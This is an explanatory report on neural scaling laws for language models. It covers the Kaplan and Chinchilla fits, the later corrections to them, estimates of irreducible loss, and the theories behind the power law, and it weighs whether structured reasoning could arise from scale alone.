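# Neural scaling laws and whether reasoning emerges from scale alone

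## The question, and the claim that scale is enough

Neural scaling laws describe an observed pattern in which a neural network's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the network, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. The best-known cases are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers took this pattern as a reason to expect that a large enough language model would learn to reason without any new idea. Others replied that predicting text is different from reasoning, so the curve for prediction error can't be used to forecast reasoning ability.

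### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. This method, called next-token prediction, needs no human labels because the text already contains the correct answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

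The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, which is the model's average surprise at the actual next token in text held back from training. Surprise is measured in nats and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", for example, the surprise at "Paris" depends on the probability the model gave it after "The capital of France is".

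- A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 scores −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats on that token.
- A model that gave it 0.9 scores −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 nats.

A lower loss is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even a skilled reader can't know what name a novelist will pick for a character. Researchers divide the loss into irreducible loss, which no model can remove, and reducible loss, which is the rest.

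Nearly all the models in dispute are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 such layers and 175 billion parameters.

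Next-token prediction on a broad body of text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before the training on human ratings as after it, so whatever ability those exams measure came mostly from pretraining.

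Structured reasoning means reaching conclusions by steps that follow rules whatever the content, and that can be combined to solve new and longer problems. If every miv is a drank and every drank is a sote, then every miv is a sote, even though the words are meaningless. But if all cats are animals and some animals are black, it does not follow that some cats are black, even though all three statements are true. Replacing "black" with "green" shows the error, because the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. A system trained on a lot of text about cats might accept the invalid argument because its conclusion is familiar. For a system that reasons, changing the words should make no difference, and a chain of ten premises should be the same kind of problem as a chain of two, only longer.

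### The argument from scaling

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for scale goes like this.

1. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and pretraining compute grow.
2. Lower loss means greater competence at what the text is about.
3. Structured reasoning is one of those competences.
4. So more scale brings structured reasoning.

The first premise is the best supported. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). There is no settled explanation for the curve's shape, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out,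 so confidence that it will continue rests mainly on its having continued so far. Measurements of loss can test only this premise, because loss could keep falling indefinitely in a model that never managed the syllogism about mivs.

Benchmarks are needed to test whether competence improves as loss falls. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to project the scores of models larger than GPT-3, had to use measured scores on downstream tasks (tests of something other than next-token prediction) because the loss laws alone do not give those scores. Whether reasoning is among the competences that improve is partly a theoretical question about what a very low loss would require and what a transformer can compute. It is also partly a question for controlled experiments in which researchers know exactly what the training text contained. The successes of the newest commercial systems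 are direct evidence about whether scale is enough only if we can tell how much of the success came from scale.

The four lines also leave out the premise that falling loss must make models smarter fast enough to matter. The blogger nost (2021) made this premise explicit when setting out the enthusiast's argument in *larger language models may disappoint you*. Nost granted that scaling would continue, that it might reduce loss to its irreducible part, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. But if the abilities people care about appear only with the last small reduction in loss, and reaching it takes a hundred orders of magnitude more compute, then an argument that scale would eventually bring reasoning can be sound and still not apply to any machine that anyone will build.

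### Where the argument came from

The claim that scale is enough is usually traced to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in field after field. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, until a more general method using far more computation outperformed it. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of people who had spent their careers encoding chess knowledge. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Since computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton concluded, methods that can use more of it win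 in the long run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*.

The essay supports the argument from scaling less than its reputation suggests. Sutton named two general methods, search and learning, and neither amounts to predicting text with a fixed design. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the point in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede language models. One can therefore accept the bitter lesson in full and still think that other methods will overtake next-token prediction.

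GPT-3 provided the example that the argument for scale needed. Brown and colleagues designed it much like its predecessor, GPT-2, but made it more than a hundred times larger. Given some worked examples in its input and no further training, it got every two-digit addition in the test right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half. Memorization does not explain this sort of result, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test set turned up in the training text. But accuracy fell to 80 percent on three digits, about 25 percent on four and about 10 percent on five. The rule for carrying works on numbers of any length, so the decline suggests that the model had not firmly learned it, though people adding in their heads also make more mistakes as the numbers grow. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits", partly because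 the training objective weights every token equally, and they listed reinforcement learning among the possible remedies.

In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) made the bolder argument that a model that predicts people's writing well enough must acquire logic, causality and common sense, because the writing depends on them. Branwen measured progress in bits per character, another unit for the same surprise. A model that guesses at random scores 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers that to about 5, and learning spelling and vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. After that, the errors get smaller and harder to remove. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, and calling a character alive and then, ten sentences later, dead makes far less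 difference than that. By Branwen's figures, people were more than 0.4 bits ahead of the models of the day, and reasoning was part of that gap.

But if mistakes in reasoning add so little to the loss, they also give the model little to learn from during training. Branwen conceded that the method might have needed more text than exists, or a different architecture, but thought GPT-3's large improvement over GPT-2 removed that doubt. Nost considered this weak evidence. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, the new model did about as well as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller with extra training on each task. Either prompting concealed much of what GPT-3 could do, or the added size had improved it rather little, and it was impossible to tell which from the published scores.

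### Whether the claim could fail a test

"How do we predict what emerges when?" Branwen asked, and answered that nobody knew. Four years later two philosophers made that admission into an objection. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, split the idea in two. On the weak scaling hypothesis, error falls as a power law of compute. This could easily turn out false, since loss might stop falling as compute grows, but they find it uninteresting by itself. On the strong scaling hypothesis, new cognitive abilities appear as error falls. This is the version people care about, and they argue that no result could refute it, because it does not name the abilities or the scale at which each should arrive. When an ability fails to appear, a believer can always wait for the next model. (Branwen had used the same labels differently, with "weak" for the view that researchers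 must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind and then scale the parts.)

An assumption that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis connects the two hypotheses. It holds that to predict unseen text well, a model must replace memorized pieces with compact summaries, and that the best summaries are models of the world that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also worry that a sudden jump in ability may be a product of the scoring rule, and that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. As a remedy, they propose registering predictions in advance.

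OpenAI had already done something close to that. Before GPT-4 finished training, it registered predictions of the model's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It based them on smaller models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results the report plots, and nearly as good for four others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, so a claim that links compute to a named ability can fail.

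It does not fully answer the objection, however. The method needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve, since a success rate of zero leaves nothing to extrapolate. It therefore predicts improvement in existing abilities, while the strong hypothesis is about new ones. The same report concedes that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Later work has tried to address this limit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) called for tests designed so that scores follow scale predictably. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted benchmark success rates to pretraining compute, and found that the number of attempts allowed per problem affects how predictable the results are. Branwen, in a comment under *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's*,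 suggested that prediction is difficult because the smooth loss curve may be the average of thousands of separate abilities, each of which appears abruptly at its own scale.

Proponents' forecasts can also be wrong. In 2022 Branwen published a list of forecasts, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and later marked the failures. The worst was that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. A mistake of that kind reflects badly on the forecaster but is not evidence against the hypothesis. The objection therefore holds against the strong hypothesis in its usual loose form, but not against any version that names an ability, a test and an amount of compute. Sceptics should be equally precise. Branwen asked them, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?", and a critic who says only that scale will never produce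 real reasoning has no answer.

### Five things called scaling

Forecasters also have to specify what will be scaled up. The scaling laws concern three quantities: parameters, data and pretraining compute. People have since used "scale" for two more. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training rewards correct answers. When a program can check the answers, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The other is inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer, whether by making many attempts or by writing a longer chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the answer.

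In this report, "scale alone" means only more parameters, data and pretraining compute, with the same architecture and training objective. It excludes reinforcement learning, because rewarding correct answers is a different objective from predicting the next token. It also excludes additional inference compute, which lets a trained model work longer on a problem without changing its pretraining.

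The effect of scale is hard to separate from the effects of training data and prompting. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, against 57 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and had GPT-4 write out a chain of thought, which OpenAI's report does not list for GPT-3.5. Some of the 35-point gap may well be due to scale, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

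Branwen's forecasts have the same ambiguity. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* suggested in its 2022 list that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance, citing the combination of language models with written-out reasoning, tree search and growing compute. Search and learning are the two methods Sutton named, so an advance from this combination would support the bitter lesson, but it would not show that pretraining a larger transformer on more text is enough.

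## What the scaling laws measured

The best-known scaling laws come from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues ran at OpenAI. They trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit. Each link had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page useful. The collection contained about 23 billion tokens, and the team kept 660 million of them for testing.

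The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. These parameter counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers before the first layer. The team excluded them because the trends then looked much cleaner, but this choice later caused problems.

### Three power laws and a joint formula

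Kaplan and colleagues isolated the effect of one quantity by making sure that the others did not limit the model's performance. They found three laws for the loss L.

- For a model with N parameters and ample data and training time, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.
- For a large model with only D tokens of data, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095. Here they stopped training once the test loss stopped improving.
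- For a budget of C petaflop-days, spent on the best model size for that budget, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

The exponent sets how steeply the loss falls. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. For the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the parameter law gives a loss of about 2.3 nats, the same as for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10 percent.

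The compute exponent is partly an estimate. Most runs processed text in batches of one fixed size, which wastes some computation, so the team estimated the least compute needed to reach each loss. Without that correction, the exponent is 0.057.

In practice a model can be short of parameters and data at once, so the paper also gives a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [ (Nc/N)^(a/b) + Dc/D ]^b

Here a and b are the exponents for parameters and data, and Nc and Dc are fitted constants. The formula reduces to the parameter law when data is unlimited, because Dc/D shrinks to zero, and to the data law when parameters are unlimited. If the training text is fixed, enlarging the model brings less and less improvement. To avoid this, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data. The formula fitted well except on the smallest training set, which was so small that the model went through all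 of it in 40 steps.

The team also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss on these texts was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount, but it fell with model size at nearly the same rate. It depended almost entirely on the model's WebText2 loss, and hardly at all on how long the model had trained. So the improvement carried over to other kinds of text, though the task was still predicting the next token.

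### Shape hardly mattered, but architecture did

At a fixed parameter count, the shape of a transformer made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Under the parameter law, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about one and a half times as many parameters, which is a small difference in a study that covered six orders of magnitude. The exceptions were extreme shapes and single-layer models. The step from one layer to two produced a visible lump in the compute curve, and the team excluded one-layer models from that fit.

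For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. With the same data and the same 1,024-token context, LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well. The transformer's advantage therefore came from using text from further back, which is also necessary for following an argument with several premises. The team also tried recurrent transformers, which reuse the same parameters. These did slightly better than standard transformers for a given number of parameters and slightly worse for a given amount of compute.

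A scaling law holds for one family of models, and another family can have a different curve, so the laws don't show that any large enough network will work. The result on shape also doesn't settle whether depth matters for reasoning. On WebText2, 3 percent of a 2.3-nat loss is about 0.023 bits per character, which is more than the gap in Branwen's "he" or "she" example. Two models whose losses look almost the same on Kaplan's plots could therefore differ in an ability that has such a small effect on loss.

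### What Kaplan and colleagues left open

In their discussion, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to investigate whether lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks, and they did not claim that it brings reasoning. They warned that smooth progress in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared it to economic growth, which is smooth overall but does not reveal the technologies behind it. Believers in scale can take this as a reason to expect new abilities that the loss curve does not show. But the comparison also gives a reason to doubt them, since nobody can tell from the growth rate alone whether a particular technology will ever arrive.

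"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported that models learn patterns between nearby tokens first and longer-range ones only later in training. A large early drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can connect a conclusion to a premise several paragraphs back.

The team admitted that it was hard to know when to trust the laws without a solid theory behind them. But they were sure the laws would eventually fail, because a pure power law falls toward zero, while the actual loss can't fall below the irreducible loss, which is greater than zero.

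Kaplan and colleagues also found that two of their own laws would conflict earlier than that. They calculated that a growing compute budget was best spent by enlarging the model quickly and the data slowly, with the number of tokens growing only as compute to the power 0.26. At that rate, the data law allows the loss to fall only as compute to the power −0.03. The compute law predicts a faster fall, with an exponent of −0.050, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two curves cross at around 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. Kaplan and colleagues called these numbers highly uncertain, by about a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

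### Chinchilla and the irreducible loss

Two years later a team at DeepMind gave that limit a place in the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

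The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. As the model and the data grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 1.69.

The team mainly wanted to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data, and they used two other methods as well. In one, they took the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each level of compute. In the other, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed levels of compute and compared them to see which size did best. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. By Kaplan's results, ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger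 trained on 1.8 times as much data, while by Hoffmann's, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

They tested this advice against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Many large models of the time, including GPT-3, had also trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by this standard they were too big for their data.

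Equal growth also removes most of the conflict that Kaplan and colleagues found between their laws. If data grows as the square root of compute, then under their data law the loss can fall as compute to the power −0.0475, almost as fast as their compute law predicts. The predicted crossing at 10^12 parameters resulted largely from giving large models too little text. Chinchilla's training took about 6,700 petaflop-days, close to the 10^4 petaflop-days at which the curves were predicted to cross.

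### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and normally shrinks over the course of training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end at that point, so short training looked worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models were very small, and that the curve of best achievable loss against compute bends slightly, so straight lines fitted to small models and to large ones give different predictions.

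Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how each team counted parameters. In the models they considered, embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, but a negligible share in large models. The count without embeddings therefore rises proportionally faster than the full count as a model grows, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

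To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 model sizes spread over Kaplan's range, leaving out the embeddings as Kaplan had. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which estimates of Chinchilla's constants they used, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs with and without embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted, close to Chinchilla's 0.50, and 0.74 without the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's learning-rate schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. Pearce and Song also cite larger experiments by Porian and colleagues, who agreed that how parameters were counted mattered most but also found smaller effects from how Kaplan's team had tuned training.

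Kaplan's trends had looked straight over several orders of magnitude, but the relation between the best model size and compute, when counted Kaplan's way, was curved over the same range that Kaplan had measured. A good fit to small models therefore did not guarantee the right exponent for large ones.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in the Chinchilla paper, but did not have the original data. They extracted 240 usable data points from one of the published charts, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Hoffmann's formula fitted these points badly. It also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20.

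Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The published data exponent, 0.28, was a rounded version of 0.2849, and with data sets of a typical size the rounding alone inflated the data term by about 13 percent. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The early stop explained the paper's margins of error as well, which were so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The corrected fit is

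L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The new fit implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The estimate of irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, a change of about four times the new estimate's standard error.

Mistakes of this kind matter less for planning a training run than for predicting loss far beyond the measured range. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, former OpenAI vice-president Lilian Weng (2026) says scaling laws are, at their core, about how to divide compute between parameters and data, and she devotes part of the review to how tricky they are to fit in practice. The division doesn't have to be exact. By Kaplan's estimates, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla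 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Chinchilla's advice held up when the researchers deliberately altered the inputs to the analysis.

Extrapolation is harder. In their survey *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that researchers differ in the equation they fit, how they train their models and how they fit the curve, and that each choice can change the conclusion. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss across one large collection of training runs, but its errors far outside the fitted range were about three times as large as those inside it. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas fitted to runs with the same ratio of data to model size did much worse on runs with other ratios. On those other runs, Kaplan's joint formula explained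 on average half of the variation and Chinchilla's 78 percent.

### What the exponents mean for compute

With Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^−0.050 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.050) = 2^20). Under the separate laws for parameters and data, halving it would take about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data, provided nothing else limited the model.

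The Chinchilla formula has two exponents, 0.34 and 0.28. Under the best split of a compute budget, the formula's two shrinking terms fall at the same rate, and the reducible loss follows a single power law in compute. The exponent of that law is the product of the two original exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. The table uses the unrounded values.

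| Fit | Irreducible loss (nats) | Compute exponent | Ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none in the formula | 0.050 | cuts total loss by 11% | total loss: about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | cuts reducible loss by 30% | reducible loss: about 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | cuts reducible loss by 34% | reducible loss: about 49 times |

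The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Kaplan's is for halving the whole loss, while the other two are for halving only the part above the floor, which is small in a large model. The ten-thousand-fold drop between 2020 and 2022 therefore doesn't mean that progress came to require that much less compute. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, Hoffmann's constants give a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is above the floor. The corrected constants give 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is above the floor. With either set of constants, ten times as much compute would lower the total loss by only about 3 percent.

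### How the floor changes the curve

On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line that falls forever. Adding a floor makes the line flatten as the loss approaches the floor, and subtracting the floor from every point makes the line straight again. The slope at any point on the curve is the compute exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With Hoffmann's constants, about a third of the loss is reducible at 2.5 nats, so the slope is about 0.05, the same as Kaplan's exponent. At Chinchilla's loss, the slope is below 0.02.

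Part of the difference between the published exponents comes from the choice of formula. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, left out the embedding parameters, and fitted a power law without a floor. The exponent was 0.066 or 0.069, not far from the 0.057 of Kaplan's uncorrected fit. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a LessWrong post that compares the two curves directly, calls the flattening unsurprising and adds that it isn't clear how loss translates into practical performance.

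Ten times the compute lowers a large model's total loss by almost nothing, but it removes about a third of the reducible loss, which is what the model has left to learn. Kaplan and colleagues thought that reducible loss might be the more meaningful measure. They imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's total loss by the same amount without making any model worse. They suggested that even a small reduction in reducible loss could significantly improve what a model can do.

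Nobody has measured the floor directly. Both estimates, 1.69 and 1.82, come from extending a curve beyond the models that researchers trained, and they apply only to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues took the floor to be the unpredictability of text, but Pearce and Song note that it can also come from limitations of the learning method. If transformers trained on next-token prediction could never learn a certain kind of inference, their mistakes on it would add an amount to the loss that more parameters or data could not remove, and the fit would include that amount in the floor. The loss could then approach the fitted floor as smoothly as the formula predicts even if the model never learned to reason.

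## What theory says low loss implies about reasoning

The measurements don't explain why loss follows a power law. Theorists have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for reasoning because only some of them imply that a model must learn some of the structure behind the text for its loss to keep following the power law.

### Approximating a smooth function more and more finely

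Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treated a network as approximating a smooth function. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A simple model divides this cube into smaller cubes with sides of length s and fits a separate approximation inside each.

1. It takes s^−d small cubes to fill the large one. If the number of parameters N grows in step with the number of cubes, then s shrinks as N^(−1/d).
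2. If the model gives each small cube a single flat value, its error there is proportional to s. If it fits a sloping plane instead, the error is proportional to s^2.
3. The loss grows as the square of the error, which for sloping planes is s^4.
4. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

Many networks produce piecewise linear functions, so Sharma and Kaplan predicted an exponent of about 4/d. For cross-entropy, the prediction applies to the reducible part of the loss. The dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, not the number of pixels or tokens in the input. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has two dimensions even though it sits in a three-dimensional room. Halving the side of the small cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters, so data with more dimensions give a flatter curve.

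To test this, they built random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs and trained "student" networks to imitate them. Dividing 4 by the measured exponent gave roughly the dimension measured inside the students. The results for an image classifier also fitted the theory well. But for language, Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the dimension measured in a small version of GPT-2 was above 90. This is consistent with the theory, because the exponent can exceed 4 divided by the dimension when the function is simpler than its dimension suggests. For text, however, the theory then gives only a lower limit on the exponent, and that limit is at most 0.044.

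A model of this kind answers a new input based on how close it is to inputs it has already seen. This works when similar inputs have similar answers, but in logic they often don't. Changing "every" to "some" in one premise can make a valid argument invalid, even though the two versions look almost the same. A network could handle this if its earlier layers moved the two versions far apart. The theory does assume that the network finds a good low-dimensional description of the data, but it doesn't require that description to contain any rules.

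### Random features

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from the covariance matrix of a data set rather than from a learned description of the data. The matrix records how much each pair of input variables varies together. Its eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, measure how much the data vary along independent directions. For small colour photographs, and for Wikipedia articles converted to numbers by GPT-2's embedding, the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as 1/i^(1+a) over a few orders of magnitude. There was no point after which the remaining directions were only noise, so a model could always do a little better by using more of them.

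Maloney and colleagues then constructed artificial data with the same kind of spectrum, in which the right answer depended on every hidden direction. Their model computed N features, each a fixed random mixture of the hidden variables, and training adjusted only the weight of each feature in a final sum. The loss fell as a power law with exponent a in the number of features or the number of training examples, whichever was smaller. If only one of these increased, the loss eventually flattened because the other became the limit, much as in Kaplan's joint formula. Each extra example carries information about one more direction, and each extra feature lets the model represent it, but each new direction matters less than the one before. The power law disappeared when all directions varied equally.

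They concluded that "probably feature learning isn't an essential part of scaling laws". Feature learning means adapting a network's internal representations to the task. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) extends the mathematics to random features passed through a nonlinear function. For purely linear features, the exponent of the data's spectrum carries over unchanged. Maloney's loss is squared error, whereas language models are trained with cross-entropy, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* points out that most derivations for losses like squared error don't carry over directly to cross-entropy.

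### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that the network learns them in order of how often they are useful.

The power law comes from adding up the loss from skills the model hasn't learned. Suppose the k-th skill on the list matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. A model that has learned the first n skills still has the extra loss from all the others, whose shares add up to a total proportional to 1/n^a. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the reducible loss is a power law in parameters with exponent a. A model can learn each skill abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly, as Branwen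 had informally suggested. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy data sets before studying how the scaling curves of large language models break down.

By the same arithmetic, with a at 0.076, a skill that is useful a tenth as often sits about 8.5 times further down the list, and so needs a model about 8.5 times larger. If multi-step inference is somewhere on the list, a large enough model will learn it, and the size required is roughly proportional to the skill's rarity. But the derivation works for any list, so a hundred narrow tricks, each good for one type of sentence, produce the same curve as general rules that come up equally often. In Michaud's theory, unlike Maloney's, the model has to learn something definite at each step, though not necessarily something general.

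### From loss to combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) took the scaling law as given and asked what it implies about skills. In their framework, an unknown process picks several skills at random and turns them into a piece of text that a reader can understand only by using all of them. Multiple-choice questions test that understanding. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know at once that the councilmen feared violence, so if a model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, its entire loss of 0.69 nats on that question is reducible.

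The main assumption is that a model's average loss on such questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its reducible loss on ordinary text. By the Chinchilla formula, increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the reducible loss, so it would also roughly halve the loss on the questions. Because the process assigns skills to texts at random, the remaining mistakes can't be concentrated in a large share of the possible skill combinations. Arora and Goyal proved that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

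This result is the most favorable one for the argument from scaling, because most combinations of skills can't have been in the training text. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four, which is about 300 times the number of tokens Chinchilla was trained on. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that were absent from its training text.

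It is less clear how much this implies about reasoning. *Skill-Mix* (2023), which describes an evaluation of models' ability to combine skills, notes that the theory never had to specify what "combine" means. Competence at combining skills doesn't imply competence at long chains of reasoning, because four skills in one text form an unordered set, while each step in a proof depends on the one before. A ten-step proof may also use only one or two rules, applied repeatedly.

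The link between loss and understanding is also an assumption, though Arora and Goyal prove a related theorem. If a model's reducible loss at some position is ε, there is a two-way question about the next word that it gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). At Chinchilla's average reducible loss of 0.16 to 0.23 nats, this limit is 57 to 68 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error rate of random guessing. A sharper version of the inequality they used halves the limit, but the question is still only whether the next word belongs to one list or another.

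### Why the curve's shape is no evidence of reasoning

A model built from random features follows a power law, and nobody would say that it reasons. Since a power law would appear whether or not a model reasons, seeing one is no evidence that it does. Maloney's derivation uses only the covariance matrix, which records only relationships between pairs of variables. Whatever makes a model capable must lie in patterns that these pairwise relationships don't capture.

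The right spectrum isn't enough by itself to guarantee the same scaling, although this argument is sometimes extended to claim that it is. The features also have to line up with whatever determines the answer. Maloney and colleagues tested something close to the broader claim by passing artificial data with 784 input variables through a layer of 20,000 random features. The spectrum of the features continued as a power law, but the loss stopped improving once there were more than 784 training examples. When they did the same with images of handwritten 7s and 9s, which have 784 pixels, the loss kept falling. They think producing the 784 artificial variables had discarded information that the answer depended on, while the pixels had kept it. The narrower claim still holds, because the features were random in both cases and were good enough to tell a 7 from a 9.

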